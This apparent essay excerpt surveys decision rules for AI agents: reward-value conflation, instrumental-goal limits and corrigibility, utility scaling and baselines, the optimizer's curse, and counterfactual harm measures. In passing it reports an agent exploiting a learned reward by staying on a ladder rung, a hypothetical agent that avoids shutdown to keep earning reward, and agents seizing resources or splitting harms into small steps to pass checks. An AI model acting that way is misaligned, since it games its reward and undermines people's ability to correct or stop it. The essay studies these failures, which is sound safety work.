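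It would be easy to give the instrumental goal too much reward, because an agent that has reached it is one move from the payoff. With these numbers, its long-run value is about 97 higher than that of the common state, and the terminal goal's is about 99 higher. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward with value if, apart from a change of scale or zero point, it has the form

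r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward, V is the long-run value of a state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed degree above zero, however small, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example, a degree of just over 0.02 is enough. The theorem doesn't imply that every slight error is a disaster. At 0.01, the agent in the example would still go on to the terminal goal.

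A common method of learning rewards can produce complete conflation, with β equal to 1. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the method assumes they prefer the clip in which the agent collected more reward. But people may also consider how well placed the agent is at the end of each clip. If they do, and each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state model, this leads to the worst result even when the terminal goal's reward is barely more than 1.

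Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in states with high value and low reward. They cite a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Using a reward learned from people, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an agent whose users want it to shut down. If it earns reward for each step towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep collecting it. These cases illustrate the mechanism, but the theorem covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues also think their definition of conflation is too strict to hold exactly in real systems.

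Reward shaping could in principle avoid this problem. If the learned reward for an action measures how much worse it is than the best action available, the best policies don't change. Agents earn this reward on average when shaping uses the value of each state as its potential. But Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others found in 2024 tests that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this quantity.

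A comparison rule doesn't create such loops if the agent uses its step scores only to accept or refuse plans. The loops can return if the agent also earns reward for the scores.

### Do instrumental goals have built-in limits?

An agent that values a step only as a means to a goal has reason to avoid undermining the rest of its plan while carrying out that step. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that this could be a basis for safer agents. They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker has no reason to care if the oven melts or the eggs break. But if the baker has to go out for cocoa powder first, melting the oven or breaking the eggs on the way would prevent the baker from making the cake. Getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits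 that baking the cake doesn't have.

These limits follow from the definition of instrumental value. A careful trip to the shop for cocoa might raise the chance of a cake from 0 to 0.9, but a careless one that breaks the last eggs leaves the chance at 0. The careless trip therefore has no instrumental value, even though the baker has the cocoa.

The limits are wider in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef has a reason not to waste ingredients or damage tools that a future dish might need. Other chefs share this goal, so the chef also has to leave the eggs where they will find them, or tell them where the eggs are. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. An agent whose terminal goal was one cake might seize them all, but this chef has a reason to keep them available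 to everyone.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that similar limits apply to most goals. If so, an agent that avoided interfering with widely useful subgoals would mostly stay out of people's way, whatever those people wanted. They suggest building an agent that has no terminal goal and respects these limits while working on whatever task it has. They think such an agent would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people understand, correct and stop it.

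Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* describes the same kind of limit in an unfriendly agent whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Its subgoal is to get control of matter in a way that still lets it make paperclips. Each smaller step, down to laying rails for a cart of titanium, must not interfere with the larger steps it serves. These limits don't protect people whose matter the agent could use, because they only rule out steps that would get in the way of making paperclips.

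Several commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's essay raised this problem. The chefs are considerate towards one another because they share a terminal goal. One commenter saw no reason for the agent to respect anyone with different goals, and thought it would instead turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. One reply was that the limits would forbid this if it interfered with the subgoals of a wide variety of terminal goals, and that whatever the agent built would be easy for others to use. Another commenter noted that a chef's limits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. People may need things that are useless for most other goals, and limits based on what is widely useful wouldn't protect those things.

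It is also unclear how strict the limits should be. One commenter expected them to be either brittle or crippling, and thought the agent would need somebody to consult when it was unsure. But an agent with only instrumental goals might have no such person. A rule against disrupting other subgoals would block some good plans, such as closing a restaurant for a necessary renovation, which temporarily stops every chef's work. One suggestion was to replace hard limits with internal penalties for whatever the agent might use up or damage. The agent could then disrupt another subgoal when the benefit outweighed the penalty, but someone would have to identify every kind of damage that needed one.

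The argument is harder to apply to conflict. In war or law enforcement, one side's subgoals include defeating the other's, so it can't achieve them without interfering. Another commenter thought the argument would fail as soon as any agent gained a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals could then restrain it. This objection is strong if the agent is considerate only because it needs other people's cooperation, but weaker if the limits are part of how the agent plans, as Wentworth and Lorell intend. They have not yet defined those limits precisely, and they leave the question of whether training can produce them to further research.

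## How the scoring of utilities changes the verdict

In the pharmacy example, the medicine was worth 10 and breaking in did harm worth 4. Expected-utility theory doesn't fix either number, because utilities have no natural zero or unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences between gambles, but many functions fit the same preferences. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, goes through the proof that a function V represents the same preferences as a function U only if

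V = aU + b

where a is a positive number and b is any number. Changing a changes the unit, and changing b moves the zero.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares length with temperature. An arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches or light years. But a temperature scale requires choosing a zero and a unit, for example by marking the freezing point of water as 0 and the boiling point as 100. The ratio between two temperatures depends on those choices. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

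These choices don't affect how an agent ranks its plans, since every plan's expected utility becomes a times the old one, plus b. A comparison rule is different because it sets a sum of n scores, s₁ to sₙ, against a single score g for the goal. After the change, the two sides are

a(s₁ + … + sₙ) + nb and ag + b

The unit a multiplies both sides, so it makes no difference. But the left side gains b once per step and the right side only once, so the gap between them shifts by (n − 1)b.

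A plan with two steps, scored 2 and 3, and a goal scored 6 passes the worth test, because the steps total 5, which is less than 6. If the designers add 2 to every score, the steps become 4 and 5 and the goal becomes 8. The steps now total 9, so the agent refuses the plan, although its preferences haven't changed. Longer plans are more sensitive to this kind of shift. With ten steps and the same gap of 1, adding 0.12 to each score would reverse the verdict.

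The sign of a score also depends on which outcome is set to zero. In the essay *Pinpointing Utility*, a normal day scores 0 if it is the zero point, but −400 if the zero point is a day spent as a whale, even though the normal day is no worse. A rule that refuses any step with a negative utility therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which outcome scores zero.

Even with one score on each side, adding a constant to the scores can flip the verdict if the rule multiplies a score by a probability. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives the example of someone who values vanilla ice cream at 3 and chocolate at 8. A 50% chance of chocolate seems worth 4, which is more than certain vanilla. Adding 4 to both values gives 7 for vanilla and 12 for chocolate, and now the gamble seems worth only 6. The mistake is leaving the outcome with no ice cream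 at 0 instead of raising it by 4 as well. With that corrected, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which is still more than 7.

The net-benefit and proportionality tests also leave out the value of failing when they use p × G. If the designers add 10 to the utility of every outcome, getting the medicine is worth 20 and going without it is worth 10. The harm of breaking in is still 4, because it is the difference in utility between two outcomes. An agent that still calculates p × G now gets 19.8 instead of 9.9. If harm is limited to a quarter of that figure, the limit rises from about 2.5 to about 5, and the agent breaks into a pharmacy that it would previously have left alone.

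### Measuring from a baseline

Designers can remove this fault by scoring everything as a difference from a baseline:

score(x) = U(x) − U(baseline)

Any number b added to both terms cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and a change of unit multiplies every score by the same factor. Temperature differences behave the same way. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C, and the ratio is the same in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. The medicine is still worth 20 − 10 = 10, whatever constant the designers add.

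The choice of baseline now matters as much as the choice of zero did. If the scores of 2, 3 and 6 are differences from one state, switching to a baseline state worth 2 less raises them to 4, 5 and 8, and the agent again refuses the plan. But designers can argue about which baseline is right, whereas a zero is only a convention.

In the laboratory freezer example, suppose the samples are worth 5 frozen and 0 thawed, and the spare power is worth 2 for the agent's calculation. The freezer has an 80% chance of failing tonight even if the agent leaves it on. Measured from the present state, in which the samples are frozen, switching the freezer off does 5 points of harm, so the agent leaves it on. Measured from what would happen if the agent did nothing, switching it off does only 1 point of harm, because the samples' expected value is already down to 1, so the agent switches it off.

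A maximiser would switch the freezer off under either baseline. Measured from the present state, switching it off scores 2 − 5 = −3, and leaving it on scores −4 because of the likely breakdown. Measured from the do-nothing baseline, the scores are 1 and 0. Changing the baseline subtracts the same amount from both options, so their order stays the same. The net-benefit test rejects switching off when the baseline is the present state, because it compares −3 with 0, a score that neither option can reach.

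This doesn't make the refusal wrong. Many people think ruining someone's samples is different from failing to save them from a breakdown, and the present-state baseline happens to match that distinction here. But under the same baseline, standing by while the freezer broke down would also count as harm. Designers of impact penalties have to choose a baseline too, and their choice determines which changes count against the agent.

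### Dividing the plan into steps

The number of steps in a plan also depends on how someone describes it. If scores are additive, the description doesn't affect the verdict, because splitting a step that scores 6 into two steps that score 2 and 4 leaves the total unchanged. If scores aren't additive, the same plan can pass under one description and fail under another.

Suppose an agent draws water from a village reservoir, and the harm grows with the square of the amount, because the first litres come from the surplus and the last ones from people's taps. Taking 10 units does harm of 10² = 100. If the agent describes this as one step, it compares 100 with a goal worth 50 and refuses. If it describes the plan as ten steps of 1 unit, and scores each step as if it were the only one, it gets a total harm of 10 and proceeds, even though the village loses the same amount of water.

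An agent can also make the opposite error and overcount a harm that several steps share. If it closes a road to make five deliveries, it might count a harm of 3 against each delivery, for a total of 15, even though it closes the road only once.

Crediting the steps in order, as the agent did with their instrumental value, solves this too. The ten withdrawals then score 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, for a total of 100, which is the harm of the whole plan. Dividing the plan into steps may make the harm easier to calculate, but it doesn't change the verdict.

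A tolerance for small harms can bring the problem back, even if the scores are additive. Designers might tell the agent to ignore any harm below 1, so that it doesn't refuse to walk on grass. A break-in with a harm of 4 could then be split into eight steps with a harm of 0.5 each, and the agent would ignore all of them. To prevent this, designers have to apply the tolerance to the plan's total harm.

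### Counting each consideration once

Philosophers who break an option's value into parts also risk counting something twice. According to *Separability*, a chapter on how people weigh the pros and cons of an outcome, the utility of any proposition depends on the agent's beliefs and its basic desires, or terminal goals.

Weirich (2001), in *Intrinsic Utility Analysis*, turns this idea into a method. He starts from the traditional practice of adding a positive weight for every goal an option achieves and a negative weight for every goal it frustrates. For example, reading *War and Peace* achieves the goal of absorbing a great novel but frustrates the goal of painting the house. The weights measure what Weirich calls intrinsic utility, which covers only the intrinsic features of what the agent wants or dislikes. Ordinary utility is comprehensive, so it also includes everything an outcome might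 lead to.

This distinction removes the double counting in the prescription errand, where each of the two steps had a comprehensive utility of 10. Each step has an intrinsic utility of 0, since nobody in this example wants a prescription or a walk to the pharmacy for its own sake. The medicine has an intrinsic utility of 10, so the whole errand is worth 10.

The goals must not overlap either. An agent that lists both "the pharmacist is safe" and "the pharmacist isn't hurt" will count an injury twice. Weirich applies his analysis to the social utility of a new safety standard, with health, security and prosperity as the goals. A break-in could reduce both security and prosperity, and somebody would have to decide how much of the damage to count under each.

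Intrinsic scores change the worth test a lot. A step that is only a means now scores 0, so seizing the power grid passes unless control of the grid, or the harm it does, is on the list. The test then just adds up the good and bad things that the whole plan brings about, as the net-benefit test does. Designers can add scores without double counting, but they can no longer use a step's usefulness as a warning sign.

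### The exchange rate between harm and goal value

In the shift from U to V, both sides of the comparison shared a unit. They often won't if they come from different sources. A company might value errands in dollars and have a separate program rate damage from 0 to 100. If the errand is worth $10 and breaking in rates 4, the plan passes the net-benefit test, as 9.9 is more than 4. If the program's designers had chosen a scale from 0 to 1,000, the same break-in would rate 40 and fail. To make the comparison meaningful, the designers have to supply an exchange rate c, so that the test becomes

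p × G > c × H

A proportionality limit also depends on the units. A limit of one quarter when harm is measured in points is the same rule as a limit of 2.5 when harm is measured in tenths of a point, so the fraction has no meaning until the designers fix the units.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does produce an exchange rate between harm and goal if one set of preferences covers both. The designers could ask themselves what chance of getting the medicine without a break-in would be as good as getting it for certain with one. If they answer 60%, then 10 − H = 0.6 × 10, so H is 4. If they answer 90%, H is 1. H measures how much the designers mind the break-in, and the pharmacist might mind it much more.

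Bringing in the pharmacist's own preferences raises an old problem about comparing different people's utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem on how to combine them. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), who regard his original proof as faulty and offer another, state it as follows. Suppose every individual and society as a whole have utility functions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

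u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The theorem supports adding up harms and benefits, but it doesn't determine the weights. Doubling the scale of one person's utility halves that person's weight without changing anything else. The indifference condition alone allows a weight of zero, so an agent that ignored the pharmacist could satisfy the theorem's conditions. A stronger condition, such as preferring any option that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, would rule out zero but still wouldn't determine the weight.

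*The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* describes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's attempt to settle the weights. He argues that if everyone's preferences have a top and a bottom, there is exactly one right way to compare how well they are satisfied. Each person's best outcome scores 1, the worst 0, and the rest fall in between. If the scales have no limits, every option is infinitely far from both ends, so comparison is impossible.

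Applying this "zero-one rule" to a comparison rule would give the two scales a common unit, but the unit wouldn't track how much anything matters. Success at the errand and the worst listed harm would each score 1, so getting the medicine would score the same whether it treated a cough or saved a life. The score for each harm would also depend on what other harms were listed. If the worst is burning down the pharmacy and breaking in is a hundredth as bad, breaking in scores 0.01. If the designers then add a harm ten times worse than the fire, breaking in drops to 0.001, and the agent becomes more willing to do it.

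### When the estimates are wrong

Even if the designers agree on a baseline, a list of goals and an exchange rate, the agent can only estimate how each plan scores. For example, it might consider 100 plans that are each actually worth −1 compared with doing nothing. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The agent accepts any plan it estimates to be worth more than 0.

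A bad plan passes the test only if its error is more than +1, or half a standard deviation, which happens with a probability of about 0.31. The test therefore catches most bad plans, but about 31 of the 100 will pass, and the highest score will average about +4.

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one passes | Average score of the best-looking plan | True value of every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
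| 1 | 31% | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.7 | −1 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 2.1 | −1 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 3.1 | −1 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 4.0 | −1 |

The agent should do nothing, but the more plans it considers, the more confident it becomes that it has found a good one.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer’s Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error was favourable. With three options of equal value, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. According to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, it rises to about 2 standard deviations with 30 options.

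The disappointment shrinks when one option is better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for the three-option case after finding an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first printed, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. The curse therefore has little effect on an agent with one excellent plan and the most effect on an agent whose plans are all slightly bad.

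The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate attached to a choice too optimistic, but doesn't mean the decision maker is choosing badly. For someone who has to pick one of several equally uncertain options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best guess. The optimism is a bigger problem for a comparison rule, which uses the size of the estimate to decide whether the agent should act at all. In the example with 100 plans, it makes no difference which plan the agent picks, and the agent does harm only because its estimate is too optimistic.

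Gelman studied this problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in decision trees, where a person learns which situation they are in and then chooses between two options. If the person values each situation by its better-looking option, they will overvalue the whole tree. These errors can add up over a long plan. When two options are equally good and each estimate has an error of one standard deviation, the better-looking option is overrated by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. An agent that makes ten such choices in a row and adds up the winning estimates will overrate its plan by an average of about 5.6 standard deviations.

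The same effect occurs in reverse with harm estimates. A reader of Gelman's post recalled the example of firms bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and will lose money. Likewise, an agent that chooses the plan with the least estimated harm has probably underestimated that plan's harm.

This also happens when the agent accepts a plan because its estimate passes a threshold, even if it doesn't pick the best-looking one. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) study researchers who attend only to statistically significant results. Estimates that are unbiased before anyone sees the data exaggerate effects among those results, especially when the studies have low power. In the example, the plans that pass the threshold of 0 have an average estimate of about 1.3, though each is worth −1.

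A higher threshold lets fewer plans through, but the estimates for those that pass are more exaggerated. Mudd et al. (2025) report the same pattern in online experiments, where companies often use the same data to choose a product change and to measure its effect. With a threshold of 2, about 7 of the 100 plans would pass, and their estimates would average 2.9. The agent would still find at least one acceptable plan in 99.9% of searches. A threshold of 5 would leave it with no acceptable plan in about seven out of eight searches, but would also block any good plan worth less than 5 unless error made its estimate high enough to pass.

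### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the agent believed about plans of that sort before it analysed this one. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (v − m)

where v is the estimate, σ is the standard deviation of its error, m is the average true value of such plans and τ is how widely their true values spread around m. The formula pulls, or "shrinks", every estimate towards m, and pulls harder when the error is large.

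Suppose the agent believes that plans are worth −1 on average, with a spread of 1. If its estimates have an error of 2, it should keep only 1/5 of the gap between an estimate and that average, so an estimate of 4 shrinks to −1 + 5/5 = 0. The agent therefore accepts only plans that score above 4. If the prior and the error size are right, the corrected values are accurate on average, even for the plan the agent chooses.

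That condition is hard to meet. In the example with 100 plans, every plan is worth exactly −1, so a prior with a spread of 1 is too wide, and at least one plan still scores above 4 in about 46% of searches. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also finds that a prior that is too wide leaves some of the bias. A prior with the wrong average can be worse. If the agent's prior has an average of +1 and a spread of 1, the agent will accept any plan that scores above −4. About 93% of the bad plans then pass, compared with 31% with no correction.

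The agent can use hierarchical Bayes to learn the prior from the estimates themselves. The 100 estimates would average about −1 and have a standard deviation of about 2. If the agent knows that its errors alone have a standard deviation of 2, it can infer that the plans hardly differ in true value. It would then shrink nearly every estimate close to −1 and refuse all the plans. Gelman and his co-authors used this method for decision trees. Mudd and his colleagues add a separate "local" shrinkage factor for each experiment, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

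Shrinkage can also change which plan looks best if the agent understands some plans better than others. Suppose it has one familiar plan that it knows to be worth 1, and twenty untested plans that are really worth −1, with the same error of 2 as before. Without shrinkage, at least one untested plan will score above the familiar one about 97% of the time. If the agent shrinks its estimates using the prior of −1 with a spread of 1, an untested plan would need an initial estimate above 9 to rank above the familiar one, which almost never happens. This matters for safety because an agent is likely to know least about the side effects of unusual plans.

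These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Positive correlation between the errors reduces the average disappointment, according to *The Optimizer's Curse*, a Chinese-language summary of Smith and Winkler's paper. If all 100 estimates share a single error, no plan looks better than another and the curse disappears, but there is a 31% chance that all 100 bad plans pass together. Learning the prior from the estimates doesn't prevent this, because a shared error also shifts their average.

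An unlisted harm is an error of this kind, because the agent that tampered with the pharmacy's orders would miss the same harm in every plan that tampered with somebody's orders. Shrinkage could still lower the score if the designers gave such plans a pessimistic prior, for example by assuming that any plan that alters other people's records does hidden harm. They would need some suspicion of the danger, but not exact knowledge of it.

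Another remedy is to estimate the chosen plan's value a second time, with fresh errors. The new estimate is unbiased because it played no part in the choice. The bad plan then passes with a probability of 0.31 instead of near certainty. Averaging four fresh estimates halves the error and lowers the probability to 0.16, and averaging sixteen lowers it to about 0.02. This works only if the fresh estimates don't contain the same errors as the old ones, as they would if they came from the same faulty model of the world. The agent also has to stop when a plan fails the second check. If it instead goes on to the next-best plan, checking up to ten plans once each, the chance that at least one passes is back to 97.5%.

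## Giving harm its own weight

An agent that maximises expected utility treats causing a loss as no worse than failing to prevent one of the same size. Many people, however, judge a doctor who kills a patient more harshly than one who fails to save a patient. An agent can make this distinction only if it scores the harm it causes separately from everything else that affects utility.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example with two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an agent that considers only survival rates them equally. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

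### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues start from a common definition in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. In their version, the designers choose a default action ā for the comparison, such as giving no treatment. If the agent does a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

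Here y* runs over the outcomes the default action could have had, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability of each, given what actually happened. U is the utility of the person affected, not the agent's. The max sets a term to 0 if the person would have been worse off under the default, so a benefit to one patient doesn't cancel harm to another. Swapping the two utilities gives a matching measure of benefit.

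Suppose survival scores 1, death scores 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, because it saves 80% of the half who would have died. The expected benefit of treatment 1 is 0.3. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

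EU(a) − EU(ā) = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore cause any amount of extra harm in return for slightly more extra benefit. To make it more reluctant, Richens and colleagues replace U with a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. If λ is 0, the agent simply maximises expected utility. If λ is 1, treatment 1 has an expected score of 0.8 and treatment 2 has 0.7. Because U already counts the harm once, the agent needs at least 1 + λ units of benefit to justify each unit of harm. A λ of 3 gives harm the same weight as a proportionality limit of one quarter.

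*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a similar measure for software that helps experts classify cases. The software does harm if an expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. The user sets a limit on the expected harm instead of subtracting a penalty for it.

The formula uses one person's utility, so when an action affects several people, the agent has to measure the harm to each person separately and then add the harms. Suppose it instead adds the patient's and the pharmacist's utilities before measuring harm. A successful break-in then scores 10 − 4 = 6, against 0 for staying at home, so it counts as harmless. Only the 1% of break-ins that fail count as harmful, for an expected harm of 0.04. Comparing the pharmacist's own utility under the two actions gives the full harm of 4.

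### What the weight changes

Harm aversion leads to different choices from ordinary caution about risk, though the two can look alike. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

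An assistant that maximises Alice's expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the clever trade. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone counts the clever trade as harmless, because the trade always leaves Alice $10 better off than the default would.

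The harm-averse assistant makes that trade only if λ is about 12 or more, because each extra multiple of the investment adds $100 to the expected return and only about $8.30 to the expected harm. At a lower λ, such as 3, the assistant still multiplies the investment by 20.

In the medical example, Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to real trial data to estimate how well different doses of the drug aripiprazole reduce patients' symptoms, and measured harm against a dose of zero. Without harm aversion, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. With a λ of 100, it was 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%, and a smaller reduction in dose halved the harm and cut the benefit by 0.2%. Near the most effective dose, small gains in benefit came with a lot of harm. These results are calculated from the model, and nobody gave patients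 the lower doses to check them.

### What the theorems establish

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any λ above 0, an agent that maximises V never takes such an action, because the other action would have a higher V.

The more surprising theorem is about agents with other objectives, specifically factual ones, which designers can compute from the agent's actions and their outcomes without asking what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary rewards are factual, including rewards learned from human feedback. Richens and colleagues prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent with that objective can be optimal and strictly harmful. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default, and that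 people's utility depends on outcomes and not just on the agent's action.

For example, with the two treatments, designers could make a factual objective prefer treatment 1 by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. If a manufacturing error then swapped the contents of the bottles, the survival rate would still be 80% for each label, so the agent would keep choosing the bottle marked 1, which would now kill people. Retraining wouldn't help, because the new data would look exactly like the old.

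The theorem establishes that such a change exists, but not how likely it is. It also covers only needless harm. An agent with a λ of 0.001 is never strictly harmful, but it will accept a great deal of harm for slightly more benefit. To calculate h, the agent also needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened to the same person under the default action.

Experimenters can't observe that directly, because a patient who takes a treatment can't also go without it. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) points out that a randomised trial therefore gives only a range for the probability of harm. With survival rates of 50% untreated and 80% treated, that probability could be anything from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. The agent can distinguish the two treatments only if it knows how they work.

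### Harm that runs in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud also show that some harm measures can give circular rankings. They measure harm as the probability that a patient ends up worse off, regardless of how much worse. Their hypothetical tuberculosis patients have six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes and probabilities | Average rank |
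|---|---|---|
| None | rank 1 (1/6), rank 4 (5/6) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | rank 2 (1/2), rank 5 (1/2) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | rank 3 (5/6), rank 6 (1/6) | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

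The measure used by Richens and colleagues avoids this because it counts the size of each harm. With a fixed default, every action gets a single expected score, so the agent's preferences can't form a cycle. The agent also can't cycle if the default changes each time to the treatment it last accepted. It switches only when the benefit is at least 1 + λ times the harm, so with λ above 0, every switch that affects anyone raises expected utility. In the tuberculosis example, the three treatments have the same average rank, so a harm-averse agent that uses the ranks as utilities would keep whichever treatment it started with.

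How the designers score the outcomes still matters. Sawant and Stensrud score the six ranks as 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, which makes strong antibiotics best and no treatment worst. Scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the whole order of treatment options, even though the outcomes keep the same ranking.

### Choosing the default

Richens and colleagues leave the default action to the designers, and argue that people also assume one when they ordinarily talk about harm. If guidelines require a treatment, the natural default is giving it, so a doctor who neglects to give it harms the patient. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural default is doing nothing, so one who does nothing fails to help but does no harm.

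Measuring harm against a default can also miss some harms. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so Alice's theft does no harm by the formula. An agent could use the same reasoning to take anything that somebody else was about to take. For such cases, Richens and colleagues measure an action's direct harm, which leaves out its effect on what other people do. Eve didn't actually steal the clubs, so with her behaviour held fixed, Bob would have kept them if Alice hadn't taken them. By this measure, Alice harmed him.

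Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility is below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Batman doesn't harm Robin by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, because Robin has no claim to them and so his utility isn't below the default. A waiter who gets no tip is below the default in the United States, where tips are a normal part of a waiter's income, but not in much of Europe.

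The definition also covers an action that prevents something worse. Bob's self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car swerves into the safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm, because the swerve caused an injury, but not as "strict" harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob thinks he could have avoided both the collision and the fence if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right, the car did strict harm. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options the car had, though it doesn't settle it.

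Beckers and colleagues object that on the rival account, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, but the account gives a harm of 0 when following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default in this case should be no treatment, because the question is what the drug did.

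They also offer a counterexample of their own. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, so by their formula the officer does no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a test of causation that lets one hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. With that fact fixed, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

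The formula is easier for a planning agent to use because it gives an amount of harm that can go into V. The rival definition gives only a yes or a no, although Beckers and colleagues have developed a quantitative version separately. Applying the yes-or-no definition is also at least as hard as deciding what caused an event, and there is no known fast, general method for that. But Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

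### Harm as a means or a side effect

However large λ is, a large enough benefit outweighs it. The doctrine of double effect, a long-studied principle in ethics, adds a condition about the role that harm plays in a plan. It allows harm as a side effect of doing good, but doesn't allow anyone to use harm to bring the good about. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turn the doctrine into conditions that a program can check:

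1. The action isn't forbidden in itself.
2. Its net utility is greater than a margin γ.
3. The agent intends good effects and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

Their program checks the first four. The fifth requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which they leave for later work.

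The second condition is a net-benefit test with a margin, γ. Unlike a proportionality limit, the margin doesn't grow with the harm. If γ is 0.5, an action that does 1,001 units of good and 1,000 of harm passes, because the difference is 1. The formula also adds up utility over every moment until a time limit, so a lasting net gain of 0.1 per moment passes if the limit is at least six moments away. A designer who extends the time limit without raising γ makes this condition easier to meet.

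Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two trolley problems, with γ set to 0.5 and each death scored at −1. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push one person in front of it, which kills that person but stops the trolley. Both actions save two people and kill one, and both meet the first three conditions.

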